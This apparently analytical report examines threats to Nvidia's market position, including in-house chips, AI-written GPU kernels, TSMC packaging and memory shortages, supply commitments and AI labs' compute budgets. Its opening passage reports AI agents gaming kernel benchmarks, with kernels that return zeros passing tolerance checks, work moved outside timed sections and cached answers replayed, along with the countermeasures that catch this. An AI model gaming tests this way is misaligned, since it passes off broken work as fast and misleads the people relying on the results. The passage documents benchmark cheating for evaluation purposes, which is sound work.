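KernelBench, the best-known test of this skill, has a simpler fault. It accepts an answer if every number is within a fixed distance of the correct one (0.01 at lower precision), so a kernel that does no work and returns zeros passes when all the correct numbers are smaller than that. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports two such kernels among its own results, although the model had not been rewarded for speed. In the same study, a model tried to improve 11 working kernels over two rounds and achieved no overall speedup.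 It returned one kernel unchanged even though that kernel ran 67 times slower than the standard version.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that some agents moved work outside the timed section, or saved the first answer and returned it on later runs. In response, the benchmark changes the inputs and clears the chip's cache between runs. It also scores kernels against the fastest speed the hardware allows, so a slow baseline can't make a mediocre kernel look good.

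Better tests catch most of the cheating. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) compared AI-written kernels with a faster standard version and added hidden tests. An audit by two AI judges led to six confirmed cheats (1.3%) among the 453 kernels, from five models, that passed and still beat the standard version. The judges may have missed some, but most of the remaining speedups are probably real. A company moving its own model to other chips can also check the result by comparing the whole model's answers before and after the move.

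### Nvidia has the same tools

An Nvidia vice-president, Ankit Patel, says the company uses coding agents to develop CUDA faster and test it more widely, according to 鲍. Nvidia has an advantage here because the agents' models already write CUDA code well. It also has more chips on which the agents can run and test their code. Shan and colleagues estimate that AMD's engineers have less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity available to Nvidia's engineers. A company with a new in-house chip may at first have only a few working samples to test on.

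Rivals can therefore improve quickly without catching up. In August 2026 AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 on performance per dollar when running one version of DeepSeek with open software. Then engineers at Nvidia and the start-up Inferact improved the B200's software, and the chip moved ahead again.

But a rival's software does not have to match Nvidia's. When kernels took a year to write, a cheaper chip might be obsolete before its software was ready. If AI cuts that to days or weeks, a buyer can start saving almost at once, and can accept somewhat slower software if the chip costs half as much as Nvidia's. AI-written code therefore probably weakens Nvidia's position overall, most of all with buyers who can check the code themselves.

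### AI in chip design

AI may also help buyers design their chips. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, work that took engineers months. Google used the system on TPUs, but other researchers disputed that it beat commercial design software. In 2025 Google DeepMind said that its AlphaEvolve system had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. That year OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had used its models to shrink parts of its own chip, and that its engineers might have needed another month to find the same changes.

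These savings affect only part of the schedule. Suppose a programme spends 18 months on design and checking and another 12 on manufacturing, testing and installation. If AI halves the first part, the total falls from 30 months to 21. OpenAI used AI to help design Jalapeño and still took a little over two years to unveil it. Today's models are much better than those OpenAI had when it began, but most chips that engineers started designing with them in 2026 will not reach data centres before 2028.

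Nvidia also uses AI to design chips, and a small gain in its chips' performance can offset a large cut in a buyer's design costs. In the earlier example, a chip that cost $1 billion to design and had 0.8 times the performance of Nvidia's broke even after replacing 100,000 Nvidia chips. If AI halved the design cost to $500 million, the chip would break even at 50,000. But if Nvidia used the same tools to make its own chip 10% faster at the same price, the buyer's saving per Nvidia chip replaced would fall from $10,000 to $5,000, and the buyer would again have to replace 100,000 to break even.

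## Scarce factory capacity and Nvidia's other customers

Nvidia's GPUs and most in-house chips come from the same TSMC production lines and use memory from the same three companies. When those suppliers sell everything they make, a hyperscaler can switch to its own chips only as fast as it can reserve capacity for them. Nvidia also has many customers that do not design chips, which limits how much it would lose if hyperscalers switched.

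### Wafers, packaging and memory

TSMC prints processors onto thin silicon discs called wafers, which it then cuts up. Vera Rubin uses TSMC's 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes, and Amazon's Trainium3 and Microsoft's Maia 200 also use 3-nanometre wafers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's output of these wafers rose from about 244,000 in one quarter to 400,000 three quarters later, but this still did not meet demand. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes 3-nanometre wafers as one of the biggest limits on AI computing, perhaps the biggest, and says that hyperscalers would spend even more if they could get more chips.

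The next stage is packaging. TSMC's CoWoS process places the processor and its memory side by side on a layer of very fine wiring, then mounts the assembly on a small board called a substrate. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* puts TSMC's capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* projected 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, about nine times the 2023 level. techsoda expected the remaining shortage to shrink to about 10% by then, while Creative Strategies, in *Masters of the Supply Chain*, expects a shortfall of 25% to 30% through 2027.

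High-bandwidth memory may now be scarcer than either. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make it by stacking memory chips, using factory capacity that could otherwise produce memory for phones and computers. The shortage has therefore spread well beyond AI. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, called it "a 100-year flood on the memory pricing" (quoted in Scott, 2026, *Nvidia's $390 Billion Memory Stockpile Deepens Apple's Margin Crisis Through 2027*). Nvidia used to buy nearly all its high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, but in June 2026 it approved all three companies to supply the newest version, HBM4.

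A company needs all three inputs in the right proportions. If it has packaging for 100,000 chips but memory for only 70,000, it can ship only 70,000. When an analyst asked Huang in August to rank the bottlenecks, he would only say that "our entire supply chain is challenged", according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

### Who gets the packaging capacity

TSMC does not publish how it divides its packaging lines among customers. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, cites a report in the trade paper DigiTimes that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half the total, followed by Broadcom and AMD.

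As a rough check, the capacity estimates above imply that TSMC would package about 1.2 million wafers in 2026 if it expanded steadily. Nvidia's booking would be about two thirds of that, leaving roughly 375,000 wafers for everyone else. Going by the ranking, AMD can have at most half of what is left if Broadcom has more, and Amazon can have at most a third if it ranks below both.

| Company | CoWoS wafers in 2026 | Share of total |
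|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 800,000 to 850,000 | About two thirds |
| Broadcom, for Google and others | Less than 375,000 | Less than 31% |
| AMD | Less than 190,000 | Less than 16% |
| Amazon, through its design partners | Less than 125,000 | Less than 10% |

These limits cannot all be reached at once, and the true figures are lower because other companies need packaging too. Nvidia's share of TSMC's lines may also be below two thirds, because the DigiTimes figure may include the packaging that Amkor and SPIL do for Nvidia. Still, two thirds is close to Nvidia's 61% share of new computing power in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's data.

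No similar breakdown exists for 2027, but the sellers' forecasts give some idea of how much capacity they have reserved. Nvidia expects revenue to grow by about 75% in the year to January 2028. Tan expects Broadcom's AI revenue to double in its next fiscal year and says he has the supply to support that. If revenue from Broadcom's custom accelerators doubles too, it will rise from about 11% to about 13% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The shift in computing power could be larger, because at Epoch AI's prices a dollar buys roughly three times as much rated computing power in TPUs as in Nvidia's B300s. Even so, capacity plans for 2027 suggest that Nvidia's share will decline gradually rather than collapse.

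### How allocation sets market share

Suppose TSMC can package 100 wafers a month and has promised 65 to Nvidia and 35 to companies with in-house chips. Buyers want 90 wafers' worth of Nvidia's chips and 50 of in-house chips. Everything sells, and Nvidia's share is 65%. Then Google releases a much better TPU, and buyers want 75 wafers' worth of Nvidia's chips and 65 of in-house chips. Nvidia's share is still 65%, because both sides sell all they can make. It falls only if orders for Nvidia's chips drop below 65 wafers' worth.

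Buyers' preferences take time to affect Nvidia's market share. If Google sees more demand for TPUs, it can reserve more of TSMC's next expansion, and Nvidia's share will fall when the new lines open. That takes a year or more, so Nvidia's share in 2026 largely reflects what companies reserved earlier and is weak evidence of what buyers would choose today.

Nvidia also rations its own chips. According to 刘蕊's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), management said on the November earnings call that it charges all customers the same prices and gives priority to those with sites ready and funding in place. That probably favours hyperscalers, which have plenty of cash, over smaller cloud companies.

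The shortage means Nvidia could lose some orders without losing sales. In August Nvidia said that customers' forecasts pointed to growth of 100% in the next fiscal year, while its supply allowed about 70%. For every $100 of this year's sales, customers therefore wanted $200 next year and Nvidia could deliver about $170. If hyperscalers account for 56% of that demand, as they do of data-centre sales, they wanted about $112. They could cancel about $30 of that, or 27%, without reducing Nvidia's sales, provided other customers took the chips.

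The unmet demand for Nvidia's chips is probably smaller than it appears. Buyers who expect to receive less than they ask for have a reason to exaggerate their needs, and Nvidia has since raised its growth forecast as it found more supply. But Nvidia expects shortages to last at least until January 2028, so a moderate shift to in-house chips before then might not reduce its sales at all.

### What Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments buys

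At the end of October 2026, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion. A year earlier the figure was $50.3 billion, according to the finance chief's commentary carried by Boardroom Alpha. The commitments grew nearly eightfold while revenue doubled.

Most of the money is for memory. The total had already reached $279 billion in July, mainly because of long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* (정, 2026). Scott reports that memory also accounts for most of the $111 billion added since then.

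Nvidia is also reserving capacity at other stages of production, which rivals then cannot use. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical parts, who should deliver more from 2027 through 2028. In November Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present level, with the addition due in the third quarter of 2028.

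Tom's Hardware argues in *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* that Nvidia's buying "effectively denies its rivals access to sufficient production capacity". That seems too strong for Google, whose partner Broadcom says it has secured supply through 2028, but it fits smaller programmes better. Creative Strategies finds that small chip designers can no longer rely on their announced delivery dates, because the largest customer controls so much of the packaging. Microsoft may be in between, since it reportedly sought capacity for far fewer Maia 300s than it has talked of installing in 2027.

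#### The cost if demand fell

The products Nvidia sold in the October quarter cost about $29 billion to make. At that rate, $390 billion would cover more than three years of purchases. But Nvidia expects to grow quickly. It is on course for revenue of about $424 billion in the year to January 2027, and 75% growth would bring the next year's revenue to about $740 billion. At the gross margin Nvidia predicts, the products sold in that next year would cost about $204 billion to make.

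Scott writes that roughly $203 billion of the commitments falls in that year. No other source gives this figure, but if it is right, Nvidia has already ordered nearly everything it expects to need. The table shows what would happen if it had to pay for all those parts but sold less than it forecast.

| Revenue in the year to January 2028 | Parts needed | Parts ordered but not needed | Gross profit before paying for unused parts |
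|---|---|---|---|
| $740bn (forecast) | $204bn | None | $537bn |
| $424bn (no growth) | $117bn | $86bn | $307bn |
| $212bn (sales halve) | $58bn | $145bn | $154bn |

If sales didn't grow, the unused parts would cost slightly more than the $77.5 billion of operating income Nvidia earned in the October quarter. Nvidia could afford that. If sales halved, the unused parts would cost nearly as much as the whole year's gross profit.

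The real loss could be smaller if Nvidia postponed deliveries, kept parts for the following year or sold spare memory. It could be larger because chip prices would probably fall and Nvidia would still owe money for later years. Huang had apparently begun to question whether the strategy was sustainable before he resigned, according to Tom's Hardware.

These commitments would also give Nvidia good reason to cut prices sharply in a slump. A product that sells for $100 might contain $27.50 of parts. If Nvidia has to pay for those parts anyway, it is better off selling the product for $50 than leaving them in a warehouse. Such price cuts would weaken the case for in-house chips, though Google would face the same pressure with any TPUs it had already paid for. In a price war like this, Nvidia might keep much of its market share but lose most of its profit.

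### The largest possible loss from hyperscalers

Hyperscalers spent $60.1 billion with Nvidia in the October quarter, out of its total revenue of $115.8 billion. If they had bought nothing and other customers had bought the same amount, Nvidia's revenue would have been 52% lower, at $55.7 billion. That is close to its revenue of $57.0 billion in the same quarter a year earlier.

Nvidia could recover from such a loss in about five quarters if its other customers' purchases kept growing at the October quarter's pace of 18%. Those purchases alone would then match its current data-centre revenue.

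The hyperscalers are very unlikely to all stop buying from Nvidia at the same time. Amazon has the second-largest in-house chip programme among them, yet in August Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud division would install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by July 2028. At Epoch AI's price for a B300, that order would be worth about $86 billion.

The calculation also depends on an assumption that may be wrong, which is that the other customers would carry on as before.

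### Who the other customers are

About 44% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue comes from neoclouds, companies and governments, and neoclouds appear to account for most of that. Nvidia expected neoclouds to have 8 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. It also said that governments buy mainly through regional neoclouds. Carmakers, banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies spent about $15 billion on Nvidia systems for their own sites in the year to July, or about a seventh of what neoclouds, companies and governments spent in total.

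Huang argued in August that these customers "don't buy custom chips" because they need someone to supply a complete system. Few of them could design an accelerator, so they will not make their own as Google did. But they can now buy complete TPU systems from Google. Nvidia's stronger advantage with governments may be that it does not run a large public cloud. A country that wants control over its own data centres can give land and power to a local company and fill the building with Nvidia's chips.

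#### Hyperscalers as tenants

Some of the neoclouds' customers are hyperscalers. Nvidia said part of the group's growth came from hyperscalers renting capacity to add to their own. Meta, for example, has contracts with CoreWeave and Nebius, and Microsoft has one with Nscale. If these companies moved all their work to in-house chips, they would stop renting GPUs as well as buying them, and the neoclouds would need fewer.

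No company publishes how much neocloud capacity hyperscalers rent, so the possible loss covers a wide range.

| Part of other customers' purchases that depends on hyperscalers | Nvidia's remaining data-centre revenue per quarter | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $47.5bn | 56% |
| A quarter | $35.6bn | 67% |
| Half | $23.8bn | 78% |

The neoclouds would probably find new tenants during a shortage, but the larger losses are more realistic in a slump.

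#### AI laboratories

OpenAI has its own chip, Jalapeño, although Tunguz, a venture capitalist, groups AI laboratories with the neoclouds as buyers that "build no competing chips". His description is accurate for the neoclouds. The leading laboratories are the outside customers best able to move their software to other chips. Huang said in August that he had "100% confidence" they would keep using Nvidia for much of their computing. He argued that their own chips are mostly for inference in one cloud, while Nvidia's run every stage anywhere.

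Nvidia is becoming more dependent on the leading laboratories. According to 刘蕊, it expects them to provide about 15% of its data-centre revenue this year. In August it said that laboratories needing its financial support would contribute about a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year, or about $185 billion at its current forecast. OpenAI alone has existing and planned commitments for about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Nvidia puts its revenue per gigawatt at $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin, so these commitments could be worth $300 billion to $480 billion. Some of them are only planned, and OpenAI's ability to pay depends on investors and its own growth.

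### How Nvidia finances its customers

When a neocloud has no long-term tenant to satisfy its lenders, Nvidia can guarantee it a minimum income from part of a new data centre. In return, Nvidia receives a share of the rent above that minimum.

Suppose a site would earn $100 million a year when full, and Nvidia guarantees $60 million of that and takes a fifth of anything above it. The lender can count on the $60 million whoever rents the chips. If the site fills up, Nvidia collects $8 million of the remaining $40 million, on top of what it earned by selling the hardware. If the site earns only $50 million, Nvidia pays the missing $10 million.

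Nvidia's guarantees came to $118 billion in the October quarter, according to 刘蕊. Nvidia had offered up to $105 billion of credit support for an Ohio campus that OpenAI will use, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings*, so OpenAI could account for most of the guarantees. SemiAnalysis's total of $530 billion for July probably also included supply commitments. An analyst on the August call added up all of Nvidia's commitments and got about $500 billion, including $279 billion to suppliers. Counting only guarantees, Nvidia's total is less than three times Google's $44 billion, rather than twelve times.

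Besides giving guarantees, Nvidia has committed $102 billion to leasing cloud and data-centre capacity, including $32 billion directly with neoclouds, according to Tunguz (2026). It therefore pays rent to some of the companies that buy its chips. Tunguz also reports that by August Nvidia held $101 billion of shares in AI start-ups and neoclouds, and that its customers were taking an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45. Nvidia attributes the longer delay to large orders by customers with good credit, so the delay alone does not show that neoclouds are struggling.

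Nvidia argues that its risk is limited because it can move chips from a customer that fails to one that needs them. This argument holds if one neocloud goes bankrupt while demand is strong, but not if many customers fail because demand has fallen, since nobody would then be short of chips.

### Whether neoclouds would switch

At today's rental prices, neoclouds have little reason to leave Nvidia and will want more of its GPUs. On the November call, Nvidia said that customers were renewing contracts for its old Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original rent, and that rents for the B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch.

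But a neocloud that cannot get enough GPUs may add TPUs rather than leave a building empty. Crux AI, a venture between Blackstone and Google, was set up to rent out TPUs, and Google's rent guarantees offer other neoclouds the kind of help Nvidia gives. Nvidia has the most influence over neoclouds it partly owns or whose loans it supports. That influence weakens if Nvidia gives less support, and Kress now expects operators to bring their own capital and buildings that already have power.

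Tunguz thinks this caution is a mistake, because it pushes Nvidia back towards the hyperscalers that are building rival chips. The other customers' share of data-centre revenue fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in the October quarter, although Nvidia had expected them to drive most of its growth. One quarter is not much evidence, and hyperscalers may have been ready for Vera Rubin sooner. But it is hard for Nvidia to broaden its customer base without taking on more risk, since many of the customers that will never design a chip also cannot pay for Nvidia's without help.

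## Research demand and revenue demand as predictors of when buying stops

AI companies need computing to develop better models (research demand) and to serve the products that bring in money (revenue demand). These uses require different qualities in a chip, so how a buyer splits its computing between them might help predict when it will stop buying from Nvidia. So far the split has been a weak predictor, and growth in the buyer's total demand has mattered more.

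### What limits each kind of demand

Research earns nothing until it produces a model that people will pay for, so a company has to fund it from other earnings or from investors. Google and Meta can draw on advertising profits, while OpenAI relies heavily on investors. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI is on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2026 computing budget at about $50 billion, so investors are in effect paying for most of its computing.

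Rivalry decides how much of the available money laboratories spend on chips. A laboratory that falls behind can lose customers within months, so it will pay extra for chips that are available now and can run whatever its researchers think of next. These budgets change quickly. OpenAI raised its target for computing spending from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The target grew by 43% in five months and could presumably shrink as fast, at least where OpenAI has not yet signed contracts.

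Research does not always need a flexible chip, though. A final training run repeats one design for weeks, and Google has long used TPUs for these runs. But experiments change from week to week, and Epoch AI estimates that they took up most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

Revenue demand depends on customers, because a company gains from adding chips to serve them only if they pay more than the chips cost to own and run. Serving customers is steadier work than research, since the same model may answer similar requests for months. A cheap chip that runs the model well can therefore be used long enough to justify the effort of switching.

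The value of a cheaper chip depends on the developer's profit margin. If serving customers costs 60% of revenue, halving that cost adds 30 percentage points to the margin. If it costs 15%, halving it adds only 7.5 points, and the engineers' work may be more valuable elsewhere. Anthropic seems to have moved from roughly the first case to the second within a year. A price war would push it back towards the first and make cheaper chips matter more again.

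### When outside purchases stop

A buyer's orders from Nvidia and other sellers are whatever its own chips do not cover:

**Outside purchases = total demand − in-house supply**

Demand is the new computing power a buyer wants in a year, and in-house supply is the new computing power it makes in a year. Suppose demand is 100, and in-house supply starts at 30 and doubles every year.

| Yearly growth in demand | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Outside share in year 4 |
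|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 | 120 | 204 | 343 | 59% |
| 50% | 70 | 90 | 105 | 98 | 29% |
| 20% | 70 | 60 | 24 | None | 0% |

If demand grows by 80% a year, outside purchases almost quintuple even though their share falls from 70% to 59%. If demand grows by 20%, outside purchases stop in the fourth year, although the in-house programme is equally successful in both cases. If demand grows by 50%, outside purchases rise for two years, then fall, and stop in the sixth year, so an outside seller could report record orders from a buyer that will soon stop buying.

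A company's outside purchases grow as long as the growth rate of its demand exceeds the growth rate of its in-house supply multiplied by the in-house share. If in-house chips provide 30% of its computing and their supply doubles, demand has to grow by more than 30%. For Google, whose own chips provide about three quarters of its computing, demand would have to grow by more than about 75%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the computing power installed worldwide in 2025 was 2.7 times that installed in 2024. If Google's demand grew at the same rate, its TPU supply would have had to more than triple for its outside purchases to shrink.

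Nvidia's income from the buyer falls sooner than the amount of computing power it sells, because each generation of chips costs less for the same work. Epoch AI puts the historical improvement at about 30% a year. At that rate, the value of outside purchases grows from 70 to 156 by the fourth year in the 80% case, but falls every year, to 44, in the 50% case.

In-house chips may be unable to serve some demand. If a fifth of the buyer's demand comes from cloud customers who insist on Nvidia, and total demand grows 20% a year, outside purchases over four years are 70, 60, 29 and 35. They never stop, and after the third year they rise with the market. In-house supply may also fail to double when factories are full.

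#### Why growth matters more than size

A company buys chips to expand its computing capacity and to replace old chips, so a pause in growth cuts its orders sharply. Suppose a company has 300 units of computing capacity, retires 60 a year and makes 60 a year of its own. If it needs 450 next year, it must add 210, so it buys 150 from outside suppliers. If it still needs 300, its own 60 replace the 60 it retires, and it buys nothing from outside even though its need for computing has not fallen.

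### How AI companies divide their computing

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference for customers. It took the research figure directly from reporting by The Information. It calculated the inference figure from the same outlet's report of a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue, which leaves 60% as the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

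Anthropic's prospectus combines computing for research and for serving customers under one heading, "compute and infrastructure". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion of that, or 27%, which fits Downing's estimate of under a third. Most of the remaining $6.5 billion presumably went on research. Kahn also puts research computing at $9.7 billion, but that is more than the whole expense, so it may include other research costs such as salaries.

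| Company and period | Research computing | Serving customers | Research as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | About $6.5bn | $2.4bn | About 73% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8bn | About $8bn | About 50% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142m | $38m | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183m | $9m | 95% |

The most reliable figures in the table come from MiniMax and Z.ai, Chinese developers that published their accounts when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their revenues were tiny, at $53 million and $27 million respectively, so research unsurprisingly took nearly everything.

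Research can take a larger share of a company's computing even as its revenue grows, as it did at Anthropic. Kahn reports that Anthropic's cost of serving customers rose by 135% in a year, which puts it at about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, or 44% of the computing bill. Over the following year, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold and research rose from about 56% of its computing to about 73%. Its revenue per dollar spent on serving customers rose from less than two dollars in 2025 to nearly seven, though part of that increase may come from differences in accounting between the prospectus and the earlier press reports. At OpenAI, research's share fell from more than half in 2024 to about half in 2025.

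OpenAI's cloud bill grew from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The 2025 bill was about half of OpenAI's total spending that year, which was $34 billion according to audited accounts cited in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026).

#### The hyperscalers

For the hyperscalers, there are only rough divisions by department rather than a comparable split. Google says about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers and businesses that use its Gemini models. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommendations. Epoch AI cites outside estimates from mid-2025 that Meta used about half of its computing for leading AI models and half for recommendations. Meta has probably shifted more of its computing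 to AI models since then.

The leading developers' research probably uses a minority of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 show OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, using a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. If research took 60% of the five developers' computing, as it did at Anthropic, it used about 23% of the world total. The rest went to ranking posts and advertisements, answering users, running other companies' models and supporting research elsewhere.

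### Computing that serves both purposes

Research and inference are less distinct than they appear in the accounts. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, a model attempts the same problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the better answers. Producing those attempts is inference, although its purpose is research. A chip designed mainly for inference, such as OpenAI's Jalapeño, could therefore also take over some research work.

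AI agents that do research make research demand even harder to separate from revenue demand. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI-driven acceleration in its progress, Rijo reports. If agents run more of the experiments, a larger share of research demand will come from running finished models, the work that in-house chips usually take over first.

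Companies can also move chips between uses. A laboratory might serve customers by day and run experiments on the same chips at night. Forlini describes Anthropic's software for sending each job to a suitable chip, which should make such moves easier. But Anthropic may not control the chips that run Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's own services, so it may be unable to move them to other uses. Epoch AI estimates that these services used roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025.

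A company can shift much of its chip use between research and revenue without buying more chips. When research use falls, the freed chips can serve customers, so the company may need to buy fewer new ones.

### How well each kind of demand has predicted purchases

Research took a larger share of Anthropic's computing than of OpenAI's in 2025, yet Anthropic relied less on Nvidia. This is the opposite of what we would expect if research favoured Nvidia's flexible chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 made up about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of that year, measured by power, and Anthropic also used many TPUs. OpenAI, which split its computing more evenly between research and revenue, relied mostly on Nvidia. Two companies are a small sample, but Anthropic's funding from Amazon and Google and its engineers' skill with those companies' chips explain the difference better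 than the kind of work does. Sacra's *Anthropic* cites a report by The Information that Anthropic now has a 15-person team working on its own chip.

Revenue demand has been a better guide than research demand to which work moves to in-house chips first, since Google, Meta and Microsoft all started with inference for established products. But Google later moved training to its own chips too, so research demand did not keep that work on Nvidia chips permanently.

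Anthropic paid a premium to get computing capacity quickly. In the quarter to September 2026, it spent $5.0 billion, about half of its computing bill, on capacity under short-term commitments, which the company says costs "significantly more" than its multi-year deals (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). This spending and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Much of the short-term capacity was probably Nvidia's, since Anthropic had begun renting SpaceX's GPUs in May. Nvidia's advantage here was that a very large number of its chips were already running, and their owner was willing to rent them out.

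#### Volumes since 2023

In 2023 Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled, although customers were still paying little for language models and OpenAI ended the year with only 0.2 gigawatts of computing. Revenue from language models would have been a poor predictor of chip orders. Companies bought because they expected AI to become valuable and did not want to fall behind rivals.

A forecast of Nvidia's 2025 AI sales growth based on the leading laboratories' budgets would have been too high. OpenAI's cloud spending rose by 140% and Anthropic's by about 170%, while Nvidia's AI sales and the hyperscalers' capital spending both grew by about 70%. OpenAI and Anthropic still used only 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing at the end of that year, so their rapid growth raised the total by a smaller percentage. The close match between Nvidia's sales and capital spending is weak evidence that one predicts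 the other, because capital spending includes the chips.

The laboratories' budgets probably became a better guide to demand in 2026. If OpenAI spends what it planned and Anthropic spends only as much on computing in the fourth quarter as in the third, their combined computing bill will rise from $23 billion in 2025 to about $79 billion in 2026. Nvidia's data-centre growth also sped up, reaching 110% in the October quarter. In May, Epoch AI said the two companies were the most likely cause of a shortage that had raised GPU rental prices by about 30%.

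Anthropic's quarterly figures, which Sacra compiles from the prospectus, suggest that computing follows revenue after a short delay. The first-quarter computing figure below is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the quarter | Computing cost | Growth on the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7bn | | $3.4bn | |
| April to June | $11.6bn | 144% | $5.6bn | 64% |
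| July to September | $17.0bn | 47% | $9.9bn | 78% |

Anthropic's revenue jumped in the second quarter, but its largest rise in computing came in the third, when revenue growth was already slowing. An investor who judged its demand for chips by its latest revenue growth would have been wrong in both quarters, though three quarters at one company can't establish a rule.

Most of the extra computing appears to have gone to research. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the cost of serving customers rose about 2.4-fold, while the rest of the computing bill rose fivefold. Revenue funds research directly and also attracts investment that funds more of it. Research demand and revenue demand are therefore poor independent predictors at a company like this, because a fall in revenue would soon reduce both.

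### If research budgets were cut

Investors could cut research funding faster than customers could cut their spending. If OpenAI still splits its computing evenly between research and serving customers, it will spend about $25 billion on research computing in 2026. Ending that spending would save little more than half of the cash it expects to use up. Without new funding, it would also have to limit the computing it offers customers, charge them more or break contracts.

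Anthropic is in a stronger position. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. A funding shock would therefore hurt OpenAI most, and OpenAI is the developer that relies most on Nvidia.

The terms of Anthropic's contracts also leave Nvidia more exposed than Google or Amazon. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments even if it uses less. Its agreements with SpaceX for Nvidia GPUs are easier to leave, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Their fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. This capacity costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Three months at that rate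 would cost almost as much as Anthropic's entire computing bill for the quarter to September.

If Anthropic had to save money in 2027, it could drop the Nvidia GPUs it rents from SpaceX and keep the TPUs and Trainium chips it must pay for anyway. SpaceX has already bought the GPUs, so Nvidia would keep the money. But the GPUs would return to the rental market and compete with new ones, and SpaceX would have less reason to order more.

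Investors have already shown some doubts about AI spending. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing, fell by more than 30% in October 2026 as investors compared spending on AI infrastructure with the revenue it produced, according to a Reuters report cited by EconoTimes. Nvidia's sales kept rising that quarter, but orders placed months earlier can keep sales up for some time after sentiment changes.

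#### Rules that slow AI development

Governments could also restrain research, as some people in the industry want. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that governments should have the power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

Competition makes it unlikely that Anthropic, or any other developer, will slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that outside evaluators are the only part of such a plan it would adopt without its rivals. The company also tells investors that it would lose to competitors if it didn't use AI to speed up its own research. A law that bound all developers would remove that obstacle, but it would reduce their research demand at the same time, which would be worse for Nvidia than a series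 of separate cuts.

A wait of two or three months would probably have little effect on chip orders, because the laboratories could use the chips to serve customers in the meantime and they sign contracts for years ahead. A lasting limit on research computing would matter more, though its effect depends on revenue. Suppose the buyer with demand of 100, and in-house supply of 30 that is doubling, wants 60 of that 100 for research, and a law then holds research at 60.

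| Growth in revenue demand | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles each year | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Grows 20% a year | 70 | 48 | None |

The figures are the buyer's outside purchases. If revenue demand doubles each year, these purchases keep rising despite the limit, although they would have reached 280 in the third year if research demand had doubled too. If revenue demand grows by 20% instead, the limit ends outside purchases in the third year.

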